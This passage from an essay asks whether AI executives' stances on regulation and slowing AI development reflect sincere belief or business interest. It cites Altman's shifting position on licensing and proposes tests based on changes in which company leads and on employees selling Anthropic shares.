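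Old private documents help more, because they can show what leaders believed before their interests changed. Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI quoted a 2015 email in which Altman allegedly promised to "aggressively support all regulation". In 2025, when he had a large company to protect, Altman opposed requiring government approval for AI models. At least on licensing, his position changed as one would expect from his interests. It moved partway back in 2026, after new incidents had given him reasons besides his interests to change it.

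The best test would be a change in which companies lead. If Anthropic fell behind and Amodei still wanted every company to slow down, including those trying to catch up, his critics would have to take his explanation more seriously. The same would be true of Zuckerberg if Meta took the lead and he still opposed a slowdown that would protect its lead. Anthropic's listing offers a simpler test for employees, because anyone who warned about AI to raise the value of their shares has no reason to continue after selling them.
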